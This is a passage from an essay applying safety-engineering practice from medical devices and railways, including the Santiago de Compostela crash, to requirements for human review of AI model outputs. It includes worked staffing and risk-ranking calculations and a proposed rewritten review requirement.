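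A safer design isn't always available. If some patients need the drug quickly, the slow motor would harm them, and the manufacturer may have to combine an alarm with an instruction. Under the ranking, the manufacturer must consider the better measures first, so it can't choose a warning just because warnings are cheap.

Two Spanish rail companies moved down this ranking in June 2012. One type of train had a system that braked automatically if the driver went too fast, but faults in it kept causing unplanned stops. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, writes that Renfe, the train operator, switched the system off with the approval of Adif, which manages the tracks. The trains went back to an older system without this protection for what was supposed to be a month.

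The automatic system was still off 13 months later, when a driver on a work-related phone call entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at 200 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. Eighty people died. The companies had in effect granted a waiver, and nobody restored the safeguard when it expired.

In January 2026 a Spanish court upheld the driver's prison sentence and acquitted Adif's former safety director. Two of the three judges found that no clear rule had required a further risk study, and that nobody had proved a study would have prevented the crash. The third judge argued that European railway standards did require the study, and that without it the whole burden fell on the driver.

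### A requirement for 31 reviewers and a team of five

In AI, human review often starts as an instruction, which ISO 14971 ranks last, but much can depend on it. Suppose an AI system gives 100,000 answers a month, 200 of them harmful. The developer's safety argument assumes that the deployer reviews every answer before release and catches 95% of the harmful ones. Reviewers would then catch 190 and miss 10.

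At three minutes per answer, the reviews take 5,000 hours a month. If each reviewer works 160 hours a month, the deployer needs about 31 reviewers, but it has five. Those five can review 16,000 answers in their 800 hours, or 16% of the total.

The number of harmful answers that reach users is

H × (1 − s × c)

where H is the number of harmful answers the system produces, s is the share of them that reviewers see, and c is the share of those that reviewers catch. If the five reviewers check a random 16%, they see 32 harmful answers and catch about 30, so about 170 get through. This is 17 times what the developer assumed.

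The reviewers could catch more harmful answers if software ranked the answers by risk and sent them the riskiest 16%. If that 16% contained 80% of the harmful answers, the reviewers would see 160 of them and catch 152, missing 48 overall. The number missed would return to 10 only if the 16% contained every harmful answer.

| Option | Harmful answers that get through | What the developer must do | What the deployer must do |
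|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10 | Nothing new | Hire about 26 more reviewers |
| Review a random 16% | 170 | Accept the extra risk or refuse the deployment | Report the shortage and keep the sample random |
| Review the riskiest 16% | 48 | Supply or approve the ranking; revise the safety argument | Test the ranking on its own users' questions |
| Give only 16,000 answers and review them all | 2 | Nothing new | Send the other 84,000 questions elsewhere |
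| Improve the model and review a random 16% | 10 | Cut harmful answers from 200 to about 12 | Keep the five reviewers |
| Improve the model and review the riskiest 16% | 10 | Cut harmful answers from 200 to about 42 and supply or approve the ranking | Keep the five reviewers and test the ranking |

The fourth option assumes that harmful answers are spread evenly among the questions. It also doesn't account for the people asking the other 84,000 questions, who may get worse advice elsewhere.

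A deployer could keep the requirement and review faster. Five people could review all 100,000 answers if they spent about 29 seconds on each, but they would have to catch 76% of the harmful answers at that speed to match the ranking's result.

The 95% is also an assumption of use, and perhaps the weakest one. The doctors Biro and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. If the reviewers in this example did equally badly, full review would let 133 harmful answers through, and review of the riskiest 16% would let 147 through. The developer's demand for 26 more reviewers would then achieve very little.

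The deployer also needs to check the ranking, but doing this on real traffic is slow. If the ranking works as hoped, the 84,000 unreviewed answers contain 40 harmful ones, or one in 2,100. Finding ten of them would take over 1,000 hours of reading, more than the whole team has in a month. The deployer could instead add 200 answers it knows to be harmful and count how many the ranking selects. This takes little time, but harmful answers in real traffic may be harder to recognise than the ones in the test.

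### How far these methods suit general-purpose models

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety work on an AI model from "downstream" work on a product where it is used. Developers mostly work upstream, for example by measuring what a model can do and hiring experts to attack it. Car and railway engineers work downstream. They would assess the same humanoid robot differently in a care home, where it must limit its force around frail people, than in a factory, where the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance.

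Whether a rate of harmful answers is acceptable also depends on how the model is used. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. In the invented example, full review leaves one harmful answer in 10,000, a hundred times that rate. This might be tolerable for a recipe service but not for a service that recommends insulin doses, and the developer can't tell from the model alone which kind of service will use it.

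The motor in McDermid's example had only a few possible layouts, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, so a developer can't write assumptions of use for them all. It could write them for a few common and risky kinds of product, such as talking toys, much as EN 50129 allows one safety case to cover a class of similar installations. For other uses, a deployer would have to build its own safety argument or not use the model.

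McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe the general ways their models fail, and that deployers work out what each failure could mean in practice. Engineers already do this with HAZOP, a method that uses guide words such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". For a medicine chatbot, these might mean a missing warning, an excessive dose and the wrong drug. The paper presents this as a subject for research and doesn't test whether the approach would find a language model's dangerous failures.

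EN 50129 has rules for equipment too complex to model completely, such as off-the-shelf computers and network routers, and a language model fits that description. For each dangerous failure, engineers must show that it can't credibly happen, prove the equipment safe to the required level, or detect the failure from outside and make the system safe in time. Only the last option seems realistic for a language model today, for example by holding risky answers in a queue for review.

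The outside check must not fail when the model does. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If the deployer ranks answers with the same model that wrote them, the ranking may miss answers that the model didn't recognise as harmful. The Welsh signallers had this problem with their screen.

Updates are harder to deal with. The railway standard requires a plan for handling changes to bought-in equipment, for example by disabling automatic software updates. If a change could affect safety, engineers must repeat the relevant part of the safety work. A deployer that did this for an AI model would have to retest its ranking whenever the developer changed the model, perhaps several times a year.

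Keeping an old version is only a partial solution, because the deployer would miss fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks and the developer may eventually withdraw it. Railway engineers face a similar conflict, since security fixes are urgent but safety software needs thorough testing before any update. McDermid and colleagues add that engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, which can't keep up with general-purpose AI. They propose automating more of it.

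### A test for a well-made requirement

A developer can use these experiences to test a requirement before imposing it. The requirement should be checkable and affordable, be assigned to someone with the power to meet it, and have a fallback in case it isn't met.

A requirement is checkable if someone can find out whether it achieves its purpose. The signallers on the Cambrian line could have ticked a box after every restart, and the records would have shown full compliance while trains ran without speed limits. Counting reviewed answers in the staffing example would be equally misleading, so the deployer should also mix known harmful answers into the queue and measure how many its reviewers catch.

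To see whether a deployer can meet a requirement, the developer has to estimate the work at the deployer's real volume. Reviewing every answer, at three minutes each, takes 5,000 hours for 100,000 answers. Five reviewers can't quite manage even 16,000 once they take holidays, so a sensible requirement would ask them to review fewer. The deployer also has to be able to meet all its conditions together, because it may receive dozens from different suppliers.

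The owner of a requirement needs the authority to meet it. A review team leader can organise shifts but can't hire 26 people or reduce the number of questions the system accepts, so the requirement should name a manager who can do at least one of these things. Where only the developer can solve part of the problem, for instance by making the model produce fewer harmful answers, the developer should own that part.

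A fallback specifies in advance what happens when the requirement is not met. The Spanish companies had a month-long exception, but apparently nothing forced them to restore the automatic brakes or stop the trains when it ended. For the AI system, the safest simple fallback is to withhold any risky answer that nobody has reviewed and refer the user to a person. Users will complain about the delays, but their complaints will make a staff shortage hard to hide.

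The developer could rewrite its requirement as follows:

- The system holds the riskiest 16% of answers until a reviewer approves them. If the reviewers fall behind, the answers stay in the queue.
- Each month, and before every model update, the deployer runs 200 known harmful answers through the ranking. If the ranking selects fewer than 150, the deployer stops releasing unreviewed answers and tells a named contact at the developer.
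- The deployer's head of operations is responsible for both rules and can limit the number of questions the system accepts.

The threshold is 150 to allow for chance variation. A ranking that selects 80% of harmful answers would average 160 in this test, but would score below 150 about once in 30 tests. A ranking whose rate had fallen to 70% would score below 150 more than nine times in ten.

The deployer has a much better chance of meeting this requirement than the original one, but 48 harmful answers a month still reach users. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable for this use. If the answers concern recipes, it might sign a waiver while it improves the model. If they concern insulin doses, it should probably refuse the deployment or limit it to 16,000 fully reviewed answers.
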